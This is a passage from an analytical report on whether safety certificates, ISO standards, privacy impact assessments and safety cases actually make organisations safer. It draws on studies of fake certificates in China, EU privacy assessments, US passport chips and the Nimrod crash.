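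The effect of close inspection fits the economists' cost model, in which a company makes the repair once an inspector looks for it. The effect of threats is more surprising. Short and Toffel argue that companies keep such promises partly because they think they should, and that a threat weakens this motive. A more cynical explanation is that a threatened company can use a promise to make the threat go away, while a company under no threat has less to gain from an empty promise.

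In either case, a regulator who orders an offender to adopt a management system relies on that system where it is least likely to work. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

Denmark encourages safety management systems partly by offering an exemption from regular screening inspections, according to OSHwiki, the EU safety agency's online encyclopedia. If the certificate's benefits only made up for the loss of inspections, that might help to explain why Danish workplaces did not improve after certification.

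Inspections can prevent injuries. California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Over the next four years, injury claims at those workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that were not inspected, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Their workers' compensation costs fell by 26%. A certificate that replaced such inspections would have to prevent about as many injuries to keep workers as safe.

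### New managers and rare disasters

California randomly chose which workplaces to inspect, so the inspected ones should have been no more careful beforehand than the others. None of the certification studies had this advantage. Matching can account for size, industry and past injuries, but not for a new plant manager who replaces old machines, trains the staff and applies for a certificate in the same year. The injury rate would fall after certification, and a study would attribute the effect of the new machines to the certificate. That might be partly right if the manager used the coming audit to persuade head office to pay for them.

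Lo and colleagues found no unusual change in safety in the year before companies began to prepare for certification, which makes a long-running improvement a somewhat less likely explanation. It does not rule out the possibility that a manager who arrived just as the preparation began was responsible.

A 20% drop in injuries is easier to detect than a 20% drop in disasters, because injuries are much more common. Suppose 300 workplaces without certificates would have five injuries each in a year, or 1,500 in total. A 20% reduction would prevent 300 of them, far more than chance would normally account for. Now suppose one site in 10,000 has a disaster each year. Even if researchers could observe a million sites for a year with certificates and another million without, the same reduction would mean about 80 disasters in the first group and 100 in the second, and chance could easily produce a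 gap of that size. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 805 certified Danish workplaces would have about one disaster every 12 years between them.

Researchers can study minor accidents in place of disasters, but this works only if the same precautions prevent both. Better gloves and tidier floors reduce cuts and falls without making a gas explosion less likely. Ghahramani and Summala cite research on South African mines where a widely used safety rating system did not reduce the death rate. They also cite an explosion at an Esso plant as evidence that a safety management system does not guarantee protection against severe accidents.

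## Inside certified organisations: interviews, site visits and the work of consultants

Accident records can show whether a factory became safer after it was certified, but not what its staff did to get the certificate. To find out, researchers have interviewed managers, consultants and auditors, and a few have watched people at work. Many of their accounts are less favourable to certification than the American injury figures.

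*Faking ISO 9001 in China* (Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, 2019) gives a particularly detailed account of ISO 9001 certification in that country. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, who also worked on the comparison of accident rates in Spain, interviewed 40 experienced quality managers, consultants and auditors between September 2014 and January 2016. The interviewees worked in China or with Chinese suppliers. China then had close to 300,000 of the world's 1.5 million ISO 9001 certificates, and its government encouraged companies to get them.

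### From the customer's request to the auditor's visit

Setting up a quality system and getting it certified to ISO 9001 normally takes 12 to 18 months. A small factory that makes pump parts might not want to wait that long if a foreign buyer will order only from certified suppliers. Most interviewees who were asked about China thought a company there could get a certificate in about three months or less, and one had been offered a certificate for about €6,000.

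The owner hires a consultant, who puts the factory's name on a manual written for other clients. ISO 9001 documents usually come in three levels: a quality handbook, general procedures, and working instructions for particular jobs. One interviewee said that a company in China needs at least the first two to pass, and that the audit team decides how much of the third it needs. An auditor who doesn't ask for working instructions skips the documents that are hardest to copy from another client, because only someone who knows the machine can specify, for example, how often to measure a pump housing.

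The auditor also expects records showing that staff follow the procedures. If staff don't follow them, someone has to invent the records before the audit. An expatriate quality manager who worked with Chinese companies called the result a "façade of paperwork".

Sometimes the firm that set up the system also audits it. This is convenient for the factory because such a firm knows "which points are important for the audit and which not", as one interviewee put it. International rules forbid a certification body from both setting up and auditing a system for the same client, since it would be auditing its own work. Close to 90% of the interviewees mentioned lax audit requirements.

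Follow-up audits can be easier still. About 70% said auditors might renew a certificate or carry out a periodic check without visiting the company. One recalled that the auditors had followed the requirements the first time, but at renewal "directly checked records, instead of going into the factory". Staff can then go back to working as they did before the consultant came, as long as somebody updates the records for each audit.

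Boiral (2011), in *Managing with ISO Systems*, compares certificates obtained like this with purchased university degrees. The company wants the certificate more than the learning, and its staff cram for the audit as students cram for an exam. Cramming may do some good, since a factory that recalibrates its gauges once a year for an auditor is probably better off than one that never does. But the auditor sees the factory at its best, because everyone knows the date in advance. The people who re-tested pollution readings in Gujarat arrived unannounced, which makes cramming much harder.

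### Four kinds of doubtful certificate

People in the trade use the word "fake" for several different things. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral sort them into four kinds.

| Kind of certificate | Where it comes from | What the company has |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Someone alters the name on a real certificate | Possibly no quality system at all |
| Unaccredited | A certification body without accreditation | Anything from an empty file to a working system |
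| Paper-only | An accredited certification body | A basic, often copied, manual and some general procedures |
| Unused | A certification body, often after the same firm wrote the system | A fuller system with invented records, which staff ignore |

About 70% of the interviewees thought counterfeits were a minority of the doubtful certificates, because a company can get a genuine but undeserved one for a little more money. Paper-only certificates are probably the most widespread kind in China. Interviewees thought unused systems were common in China and many other countries.

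Interviewees disagreed about unaccredited certificates. Two international consultants thought these were not necessarily fake, since ISO does not require certification bodies to be accredited. Another interviewee described a typical issuer as "just a man with a printer", who also owns the supposedly independent body that accredits him. Certification bodies with a respectable parent company can also issue fake certificates. One consultant had sat on the advisory board of a certification body that opened an office in China. Within weeks, the office sent some 700 certificates to the United States for approval. The American staff realised the certificates were fake, closed the office and reported it.

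A public register would expose counterfeit certificates. Without one, buyers have to check certificates by phone and email, which often takes days or weeks. ISO planned such a database for 2014 but did not launch it. EU law makes counterfeiting harder because each member state appoints a single accreditation body with official authority. Neither measure would do much about paper-only certificates or certificates for unused systems, because an accredited body can issue both and the register would list them as valid. To detect them, somebody has to visit the factory and ask machine operators what their instructions are.

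One auditor found that staff at factories with off-the-shelf systems knew very little about ISO 9001 or their own supposed quality documents.

### What customers check

A customer learns very little from a certificate that anyone can buy. Suppose 50 of 100 suppliers are careful and all 50 hold a certificate. If 10 of the careless suppliers also hold one, a customer who picks a certified supplier at random has an 83% chance of getting a careful one. If 40 of them do, the chance falls to 56%, hardly better than the 50% chance the customer would have by ignoring certificates.

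Several of the managers interviewed about China had stopped relying on certificates and audited their suppliers themselves, as thoroughly as if the suppliers had no certificate. The supplier still had to pay for the certificate, and the customer paid for the inspection it was supposed to replace.

Such inspections may do more than the certificate to change how the supplier works. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected those customers to impose. The economists' cost model predicts this if the customer is treated as the inspector. Two factories with identical certificates may therefore run very differently, depending on who buys from them.

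An interviewee told Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral that people in China used to buy certificates from the Canadian Standards Association's scheme, until the association added so many requirements in China that Chinese companies began going to the United States for them. This is one person's account, but any company that can choose its certifier can avoid stricter requirements in the same way.

Research in Spain suggests that customers play a smaller part. In *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* (2015), Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral drew on 65 interviews with managers and ordinary employees at eight firms that had long used the standard. They concluded that firms adopted it symbolically mainly because of internal circumstances, contrary to the usual view that outside pressure is responsible. In *An empirical study on the ceremonial adoption of ISO 9000 in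 Basque organisations*, Heras-Saizarbitoria reached the same conclusion from interviews and from observing the work. That study also covered eight organisations, possibly the same eight, so it may not be independent support.

The Chinese and Spanish findings could both be right. If all eight Spanish firms had customers who asked for a certificate but never checked whether the firm followed the standard, differences between customers could not explain why some firms took it more seriously than others. The explanation would have to lie inside the firms, perhaps in an owner who cared about quality or a quality manager whom the foremen respected. Customers probably varied more in how much they checked among the Chinese firms that Christmann and Taylor studied.

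### Managers who choose which rules to follow

A company does not have to invent a whole quality system to depart from the standard. Georgiev and Georgiev (2023), in *Decoupling of a management standard*, compared 21 Bulgarian organisations certified to the 2008 edition of ISO 9001. Managers deliberately disregarded some of the requirements on top management's commitment and on documents, and used informal practices instead. Their organisations had formally adopted these requirements, and auditors had certified that they complied. Emil Georgiev, in *Domestication of Standardization*, calls such practices "domestication", because managers adapt the standard to the organisation while still getting the certificate. (He is not the law professor who objected to the SEC's proposal.)

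The requirements on top management are among the more harmful ones to skip. Suppose a quality manager finds that a worn gauge is letting faulty parts through, and only the director can approve a new one. The standard requires senior managers to review the quality system, which gives the quality manager a scheduled chance to ask for one. If the director just signs minutes that somebody else has written, the problem may be on file for years while the gauge stays in use.

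It is also fairly easy to tell whether a director attended a review or whether staff keep a record up to date. Vague wording therefore cannot fully explain ritual compliance, since managers also ignore requirements they understand. Clear wording makes a breach easier to prove, but only if an auditor looks for it.

Georgiev and Georgiev recommend a more flexible standard. This makes sense where a rule doesn't suit an organisation's work, like the required curriculum in Meyer and Rowan's school. But if the director skips the review out of boredom, relaxing the rule would make the certificate more truthful without getting the gauge replaced. The research also covers only Bulgaria, and managers elsewhere may disregard other parts of the standard.

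Some organisations follow a standard but achieve little of its purpose. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) examined nine Canadian organisations certified to the environmental standard and found a good deal of ceremony, along with real but mostly administrative gains. For example, a plant might end up with a complete list of its waste permits and who is responsible for each. That could help it avoid missed deadlines and fines, but the plant would produce as much waste as before.

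Ferron Vilchez (2016) places Boiral among several critics who think some firms use ISO 14001 to win approval without necessarily putting it into practice. The same paper cites many studies that report benefits, including organisational and commercial gains and a better reputation. A better reputation is weak evidence against the critics, because a firm whose system exists only on paper can gain one too, at least until customers find out.

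### Where the standard takes hold

Other companies make real use of the same standards, often with help from the same kind of consultant. *A study of the ISO 9000 certification process* examined consultants and their clients in Catalonia and identified three types of company behaviour. The companies that benefited most saw the certificate as one more step towards total quality management, in which all staff continually work to improve quality. Companies sceptical about ISO 9000 were more likely to think poorly of their consultant's work.

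It is hard to say which caused which. A sceptical owner may hire the cheapest consultant and get a copied manual, or may get good advice and ignore it. Using a template does not by itself lead to ritual compliance. A small firm with no quality specialist needs a starting point, and a generic procedure can become useful if the foreman corrects it until it describes the job, which is unlikely when nobody has a reason to do so.

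Companies' reasons for seeking certification seem to affect how fully they carry out a standard, and early and late adopters tend to have different reasons. Iatridis, Kuznetsov and Whyman studied small and medium-sized Greek firms certified to ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001. Early adopters mostly wanted greater efficiency or followed their own sense of good practice, and they tended to carry out the requirements. Late adopters were more likely to be responding to pressure or copying others, and less likely to commit fully.

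If this holds elsewhere, a certificate becomes less informative as it becomes more popular, even if neither the standard nor the auditors change. Compulsory certification would bring in the least willing firms. Research on a standard's first adopters would then overstate its effect on later ones.

### How common the problem is

A senior auditor who inspects Chinese suppliers for American clients told Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral that 50% of the certificates he saw were fake. An international consultant put the figure for China at 75%, but he counted every certificate that broke the international rules on accreditation and auditing, including kinds that other interviewees did not consider fake. Both men work in a trade that gains business when customers distrust certificates. The researchers found interviewees partly through referrals, and people tend to refer colleagues who share their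 views.

A survey promoted by China's national accreditation body, and published by the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2015, produced much more favourable results. Of the nearly 7,000 company representatives surveyed, 75% rated the credibility of certification bodies in China as good or very good. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral suspect that many gave the answer they thought was expected. A company that holds a certificate also has little reason to criticise the body that issued it.

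The survey's figures on timing are more useful, because they rely less on opinion. Only 7% of the organisations said they had got their certificate within three months, rising to almost 12% among those certified in the previous three years. This seems inconsistent with the interviewees' view that three months or less was typical. But another 34% had taken four to six months, so around two fifths were certified in six months or less, well under the usual 12 to 18. Some of these were probably well-run companies that already did most of what the standard requires. An accreditation body should look at the others first, and UNIDO's report recommended paying special attention to organisations that claim to have set up their system in three months or less.

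Certification fraud occurs in many countries, so the interviewees' widely shared view that Chinese culture is more tolerant of counterfeiting is not a convincing explanation. Some of the same interviewees described similar fraud in Europe and North America, and an American accreditation body has published notices of fake certificates from Spain, Italy, Sweden and the United States. An advertisement in India offered ISO 9001 certification within 10 working days. In all these countries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, and checking a document is much cheaper than watching people work. These cases don't show, however, that the problem is equally common in each country.

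### Whether the injury figures can also be right

These interviews are consistent with the American finding that certification reduced injuries by about 20%. Suppose 100 workplaces have five injuries each before certification, or 500 in total. If half of them adopt the system only on paper and see no change, while the other half cut their injuries by 40%, the total falls to 400, a reduction of 20%.

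The same arithmetic limits how common paper systems can have been at those workplaces. If three quarters of them had changed nothing, the remaining quarter would have had to prevent 80% of their injuries to produce the same average, which is hard to believe. So if the American estimate is roughly correct, a figure like the consultant's 75% for China cannot hold for the American workplaces. The two estimates are compatible, since he was talking about another country and a standard for quality, not safety. The American researchers also got their list of workplaces from certification bodies, which would exclude workplaces with counterfeit certificates.

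The Danish results show no clear improvement after certification, which is consistent with a larger share of paper systems. The Danish survey of safety work found signs of them at only a small group of workplaces, but it relied on the workplaces' own reports. Timing may also have contributed. The Danish accident data begin in 2010, when the safety standard was already eleven years old, whereas the American certification records go back to the 1990s. If Danish employers were mostly late adopters, the Greek research suggests that they would have been less committed, but no one has tested this.

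If researchers knew which certified workplaces used their systems, they could compare the accident records of those workplaces with the records of the rest. Researchers call the extent of this use "internalisation". Tari et al. (2020), who reviewed the research on quality standards, found that it remained unclear how to measure internalisation and how it affects performance. Managers who have signed minutes of reviews that never took place are unlikely to tell a researcher. Yet most studies had relied solely on managers' opinions, without hearing from employees or observing them at work, as Heras-Saizarbitoria (2011) pointed out in *Internalization of ISO 9000*.

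## Reviews of privacy impact assessments and the people who write them

Researchers have mostly had to judge privacy impact assessments by reading them and questioning the people who write them. They can compare a factory's safety certificate with its accident record, but they have no similar record of privacy harms. If a stranger secretly reads the chip in a traveller's passport, the traveller will probably never find out, so nobody can count how often it happens.

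Of the three regimes, privacy impact assessment is the closest to AI developers' assessments of their own models' risks. In both, the harm is hard to measure, the assessors usually work for the organisation that wants to go ahead, and there is no settled threshold for acceptable risk. Financial reporting has a threshold, at least on paper, in the material weakness, but EU privacy law mostly leaves the company to decide which remaining risks are high enough to take to the regulator.

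Suppose an office wants cameras at its entrance. It scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, each on a scale of 1 to 4, and treats anything above 8 as high. If one team gives misuse of the footage a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, the score is 6 and it installs the cameras. Another team that chooses the same severity but a likelihood of 3 gets 9 and has to call the regulator. Nobody can show that either team is wrong without knowing how often such footage is misused. *Privacy impact assessments in the wild*, a research review by Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), reports that practitioners see this scoring as a vague task. AI developers have one advantage because they can test a finished model, while a privacy team often has only a design.

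### What the documents contain

In *Privacy impact assessment reports*, Wadhwa (2012) examined published assessments from five countries, apparently the first review of the actual documents. Wadhwa called for a central repository and for research into how closely assessors follow their own countries' methods. Iwaya and colleagues cite the paper for the complaints that organisations do assessments perfunctorily, government agencies make them hard to find on their websites, companies publish almost none, and there is little evidence that assessments achieve their aims.

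The following year, Wright, Wadhwa and colleagues searched for every public assessment in the UK on behalf of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. *Privacy impact assessment and risk management* (2013) reports that they found 26, only two of them from industry. Yet more than two thirds of the organisations that answered their questionnaire said they had carried out at least one, and some claimed far more. Several of the published assessments included a promise to update them if the project changed, but the researchers found only one update.

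The reviewers found that organisations had written almost all of the public assessments before the project was final, when the findings could still affect the design. This counts against the common complaint that assessments come too late. But an organisation that wrote its assessment after buying the system has less reason to publish it, so late assessments may well be more common among the unpublished ones.

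Outsiders still see few privacy impact assessments. In June 2025, someone asked the ICO for the assessments that organisations had sent it for consultation since 2019, and the ICO withheld them (*IC-389613-Y3P2*, 2025). Organisations have to consult the ICO only when a project's remaining risks are high, so these assessments probably describe some of the riskiest projects in the country.

Regulators can read privacy impact assessments that researchers can't. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, which have to write these assessments under a law much like the GDPR. In 2020 it asked the institutions how their assessments were going and received 40 replies, along with the full text of 17 finished assessments. These ran from five to 55 pages, averaging just over 16. The EDPS thought five pages too few for a proper analysis, though it considered length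 a weak indicator of quality.

Some of the assessments concerned security cameras at buildings on likely routes of political demonstrations. Almost none mentioned that filming might discourage people from protesting, although the EDPS's guidance gives this as an example. Some listed the demonstrators as a possible threat to the building, which is a risk to the institution, whereas the law requires an assessment of the risk to the people being filmed.

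The institutions also sent in the short forms they use to decide whether a project needs a full assessment. The EDPS concluded that for some institutions, filling in these forms was "a mere box-ticking exercise". One institution's form had every box marked "no" and nothing else on it. Another institution filled in the form for a scheme that followed up on staff health during the COVID-19 pandemic and also recorded the symptoms of people living with staff. It ticked the box for sensitive data but answered "no" on vulnerable people, even though the households might include children. The form did not ask for a reason, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone had considered this.

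Forms that made the project's owner explain each answer gave better evidence that the owner had thought about it. This result is useful because a regulator can easily change the form. Required explanations can become boilerplate too, but a reader can at least spot a bad one.

### What the authors say about them

The EDPS sent its questions to each institution's data protection officer. One officer reported that project teams toned down the risks or chose safeguards for their own convenience, without recording why. Another said the teams saw no benefit in the exercise and did it only because the officer insisted. Others were much more positive. One said that an assessment had made the project's owner think through the processing in detail, identify what could go wrong and improve the result.

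Officers also did work that belonged to the project team. Eleven said they helped draft assessments, and several complained that the team left most of the writing to them. An officer who drafts an assessment is poorly placed to give independent advice on it. Even so, 19 of the 28 officers who rated their involvement were "very much" satisfied with it.

Six of 39 institutions used outside consultants for at least part of the work, and the EDPS concluded that consultants were no "silver bullet". One of these institutions had found that IT security firms saw the assessments as a chance for new business but struggled because they lacked expertise in data protection.

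Iwaya and colleagues describe similar problems elsewhere. In focus groups run by Ferra and colleagues, practitioners said that organisations often complete an assessment as standard practice and then put it "on a shelf", where it serves as a metric. Such an assessment is mainly useful for showing that the organisation complied. The practitioners also described organisations that considered the risks to themselves but neglected those to their customers, the same mistake the EDPS found in the camera assessments.

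Whoever writes the assessment usually depends on the people who want the project. One practitioner in New Zealand observed that employees and consultants make their living by pleasing those who pay them. An account from Hong Kong describes tension over the final text, as clients tried to mask the main problems so that critics could not use the document against them. Publishing every assessment might make this worse, because people are less candid when they expect outsiders to read what they write. Keeping every assessment secret would prevent critics from reading any of them. A regulator with enough staff could avoid some of both problems by reading the full text and publishing a summary.

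A little evidence suggests that signatures help. A Dutch field study found that when project owners, managers, executives or similar people had to sign off the assessment, they became more involved and the documents improved. But the study relied on interviews with data protection officers, who were judging a process they helped to run. It also found that organisations rarely audited their assessments, so few would have checked whether a better document led to a safer system.

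### Forty-five studies and little evidence of effect

Iwaya and colleagues searched four research databases, screened 746 records, and ended up with 45 studies of how organisations use privacy assessments in practice. Thirty contained original research, and most of the rest were people's accounts of their own experience. Only four used quantitative methods, and all four were surveys.

The surveys were weak. Most relied on whoever was convenient to ask, and none reported margins of error. The one with a representative sample had replies from 17 of the EU's 27 national data protection authorities, but it collected their opinions about assessments and did not measure what assessments achieve. Iwaya and colleagues conclude that there is still too little evidence that assessments work.

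None of the 45 was a controlled comparison of projects with and without an assessment. Researchers have studied whether certification reduces injuries, though the American and Danish results differ, but they have hardly begun to ask a comparable question about privacy assessments. The lack of comparisons doesn't show that the assessments fail, and a study of leaks alone would miss much of their purpose, since an assessment might lead a company to collect less data or drop a project. But a legislator who adopts them as a model is relying mostly on case studies and expert opinion.

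### Two agencies and one statute

*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) contains the most instructive of these case studies. It compares two US government departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Such chips can be read from a distance without the traveller noticing. The E-Government Act required both departments to write privacy impact assessments, and the White House gave both the same guidance, which was to identify the threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, explain the final design and state what they had changed because of the assessment.

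The State Department wanted every new US passport to carry a radio-readable chip holding the printed details and a digital photograph. Its published privacy impact assessment was a page and a half long and did not mention radio technology, any privacy risk or any alternative. The proposed rule, published in February 2005, rejected encryption on the ground that the chip held only information already readable on the passport's data page. But someone has to be holding the open passport to read that page, whereas a stranger with a reader nearby might learn an American's nationality from the chip.

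The department's staff knew about this danger. Internal documents, later released under freedom of information law, show that they were discussing "skimming", or reading a chip without permission, in January 2003. They did not ask for tests until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. After public criticism, the department added shielding to the cover, a code that restricts access to authorised readers, and encryption. The changes contributed to a year's delay, and by then nobody was asking whether a radio chip had been the right choice.

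The Department of Homeland Security planned to put radio tags in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they left the country. The tags were part of US-VISIT, the department's system for tracking visitors' arrivals and departures. Each tag would hold only a number, and the traveller's details would stay in a database. The department published two assessments of US-VISIT, of eight and 33 pages. They described the flow of data and who had access to it, and listed each threat beside its countermeasure. The department's privacy chief also met privacy and immigration groups, and some of their concerns led to changes in later assessments and in the design.

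White House guidance did not require an assessment for a system that covered only foreigners, so Homeland Security did more for people it could have left out than the State Department did for American citizens.

Bamberger and Mulligan offer three explanations. The first is the privacy chief, Nuala O'Connor Kelly. Congress had created her post, she reported directly to the department's head, and she used her annual report to Congress to claim independence from the department and the White House. She stopped either from editing her office's assessments. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, a post that was later vacant for more than a year.

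The second explanation is her staff. She hired lawyers, technologists and people with experience in government, and placed privacy officers inside the department's operating units, including US-VISIT. These officers could raise problems while engineers were still choosing the design. The third is an outside committee of privacy and security experts, which met every quarter, set its own agenda and called in officials to explain their projects. People who must defend a decision to a critic whose views they don't know tend to think through objections beforehand.

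The dates weaken the third explanation. Homeland Security had already published the two 2004 assessments when it announced the committee's first members in February 2005, so the committee could have influenced only later work. The department also finished its feasibility study of the radio tags in January 2005. The two assessments cover a much larger system than a passport chip, which probably accounts for some of their extra length.

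According to DHS, it first published the US-VISIT assessment on 4 January 2004, when it began deploying the system. Senator Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, complained that the assessment should have come before the department bought the technology.

Homeland Security dropped the radio tags in 2007. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy assessments made it much easier to examine the plan closely enough to reach that decision. The department said it dropped the tags because they could not do their job, and the GAO had pointed out that they could not show whether the person leaving was the one who had arrived. The department might have abandoned tags that failed in tests even without a privacy assessment, so its decision is weak evidence of the assessments' influence. The changes that followed the meetings with outside groups are better evidence.

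State's short document was typical of the department. CDT (2008), a digital rights group, told the Senate that most of State's assessments ran to one or two pages, compared with 25 to 35 at Homeland Security. CDT had written to the Secretary of State about the passport assessment in 2007 and got no reply. In March 2008 it emerged that contractors' employees had looked at the passport files of three presidential candidates, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and John McCain. Nextgov's *No Hearings on Privacy Assessments?* (2008) reports that CDT's deputy director linked this to agencies' lax assessments. A good assessment would have stated who could open the files, although that alone would not have stopped anyone from opening them.

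Counting documents would have reversed the ranking of the two departments, putting State ahead of Homeland Security. In official figures for 2006, State claimed up-to-date assessments for 151% of the systems that needed one, an impossible figure caused by a difference in terminology. Bamberger and Mulligan report that Homeland Security had no compliant assessment for 76% of its systems. Its work on US-VISIT was therefore far from typical, which suggests that even an energetic privacy office could give only a few projects that much attention.

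The law was worded the same for both departments, so its wording cannot explain the difference between them. The comparison suggests that what mattered was having someone inside the department who wanted the answer and had the standing to insist on it. But it covers only two projects, and Kelly was among those interviewed about why her office had succeeded. The arrangement was also fragile. After she resigned, the post was empty for ten months, and her successor was less assertive and less experienced in privacy policy.

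Bamberger and Mulligan think outside enforcement could make good practice last longer, and point to an older law on environmental impact statements. Many agencies resisted that law at first, and one early critic predicted that it would produce little beyond law review articles and consulting contracts. Agencies came to take the statements more seriously after courts began halting projects with inadequate ones and a White House council issued increasingly detailed guidance. By 2008, nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court. A judge had also refused to release draft assessments to a campaign group because the agency had not yet made its decision, even though outside comments can do the most good at that stage.

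### Privacy officers and engineers

Bamberger and Mulligan also interviewed corporate privacy chiefs whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and published the results as *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). These officers thought vague law strengthened their position. The Federal Trade Commission could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without listing them in advance, so a company needed someone who could anticipate what regulators and customers would object to. A precise rule might have reduced the job to checking a list.

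The law professor Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and other technologists, as well as lawyers who draft privacy notices, for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). Many of the technologists understood privacy narrowly, for example as keeping data secure, and it hardly affected their designs. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy law and argued that training sessions, audits and paper trails were starting to replace real protection. He warned that this would weaken the law itself if regulators and courts accepted them.

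Both accounts could be true of the same company. A privacy chief may persuade the board to adopt a strict policy while an engineer three levels down has never met anyone from the privacy office. The privacy chiefs were chosen for their reputation, so their companies were probably better than average, and people tend to overstate their own influence. Waldman's interviews may understate the privacy office's influence, because an engineer may not know that the office changed a product before the work reached her. Neither set of interviews measured what happened to customers' data.

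The two sides also interpret copying differently. Bamberger and Mulligan found that privacy officers in both companies and government look to their peers for guidance where the law does not define success, and think this brought detailed risk analysis to Homeland Security. In Edelman's and Waldman's accounts, the same habit spreads procedures that look good whether or not they work. Which of these happens may depend on whether officers can see the results of their peers' procedures, because otherwise they can copy only what other companies say they do.

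Kelly placed privacy staff inside operating units, which directly addresses Waldman's complaint. This costs more than using a template, and a company can sign the same statement without doing this.

### What California executives swear to

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules, in effect since 1 January 2026, that require many companies to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data. *California’s Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements*, by Ridgway, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, says these uses include selling personal data, handling sensitive data and using personal data to train automated decision-making technology. A senior executive must send the agency a summary, signed under penalty of perjury. For assessments done in 2026 and 2027, the summary is due by 1 April 2028, according to the rule's text on myctrl.tools.

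The short summary gives the period covered, the number of assessments for each kind of activity and the categories of personal information involved. The full assessment stays with the company unless the authorities ask for it. The table sets out what the oath covers.

| The executive swears that | The executive does not swear that |
|---|---|
| The company carried out risk assessments for the activities covered by the rules | The assessments found the most important risks |
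| The information in the summary is true and correct | The company rated the likelihood and severity of those risks correctly |
| The executive is directly responsible for the company's compliance with the assessment rules and knows enough to give accurate information | The benefits of using the data outweigh the risks to consumers |
| The executive has authority to submit the information | The safeguards work, or are even in place |

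Almost everything in the left-hand column is either an attestation that a process was followed or a fact about the signer. A prosecutor could easily prove some of it false, for example if a company reported 12 assessments and had done none. The right-hand column contains the judgements that determine whether consumers are any safer. An executive could truthfully swear to a summary of 12 assessments even if all of them missed the main danger.

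The columns overlap somewhat. The rules specify what an assessment must contain, so a blank form would probably not count as one, and an oath that it did could be false. A thin but complete assessment could count, however. The EU institutions' camera assessments would probably have supported an honest oath that an assessment had been done, even though most of them ignored the effect on protesters.

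The oath covers less than an American chief executive's certification of financial controls. That certification involves a published conclusion, which a later restatement can at least cast doubt on. The California summary contains no conclusion about risk, so even a serious privacy failure might not contradict anything in it.

Requiring an executive to name herself as responsible may still improve the work behind the summary. She will probably ask whether the assessments exist and who did them, which would be progress at companies that have none. But if she relies on signed statements from the people below her, their doubts can fail to reach her, as can happen in finance.

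Ridgway and colleagues, whose firm sells advice on these filings, recommend that lawyers present the company's programme accurately but "without volunteering detail that invites unnecessary scrutiny". They warn that loose descriptions could attract regulators or help people who sue the company. They also advise companies to find and fix problems before they submit anything or keep a final report. This could protect consumers, because the problems get fixed. But if the final report describes only the repaired system, a regulator cannot see what the assessment uncovered or whether it changed anything, both of which the White House guidance of 2003 asked agencies to record.

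California's separate rule on cybersecurity audits requires an independent auditor, but the company sends the agency only an attestation and contact details. Ridgway and colleagues say the agency can get the audit report only by legal compulsion, whereas it can simply request a risk assessment, which the company writes itself.

Companies probably fear being penalised for what they do with data more than they fear the perjury clause. In May 2026, California announced a settlement of more than $12 million with a large company over the sale of customers' location and behavioural data, almost five times the previous record under the state's privacy law. The case also led to private lawsuits and action by other states. If the agency regularly asks for full assessments and compares them with what companies do, a thin assessment becomes risky to keep on file. If it collects only the summaries, it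 will know how many assessments each company has done but very little about their quality.

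## When certificates failed: an aircraft, a factory and a compliance start-up

Outsiders seldom read a privacy assessment in full, but after a fatal accident, investigators may spend years on a single safety file and question the people who signed it. They can find out how people came to sign without supporting evidence, but not how often that happens.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe, in a bay with no fire suppression system. The aircraft's makers had fitted the pipe in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger had existed for about 17 years.

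*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, laid much of the blame on the aircraft's safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The writers list the hazards, judge how serious each one is and record what keeps it under control. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, and some AI developers now write them for their models.

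*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of Haddon-Cave's summary, describes the work of three organisations on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, compiled the first two parts. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the hot pipe, H73, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained.

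The customer, the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod, put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case, did not read the reports carefully, and signed the work off. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, also signed it off without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then worked through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

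This failure looks obvious, and hindsight explains little of that, because the danger was already on the list as H73. A signer who had counted the open hazards would have known that the work was unfinished. There was also a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

Haddon-Cave found that most people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into "a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". Thirty years without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a fleet with a 2% chance of a catastrophic fire each year would have a 55% chance of going 30 years without one.

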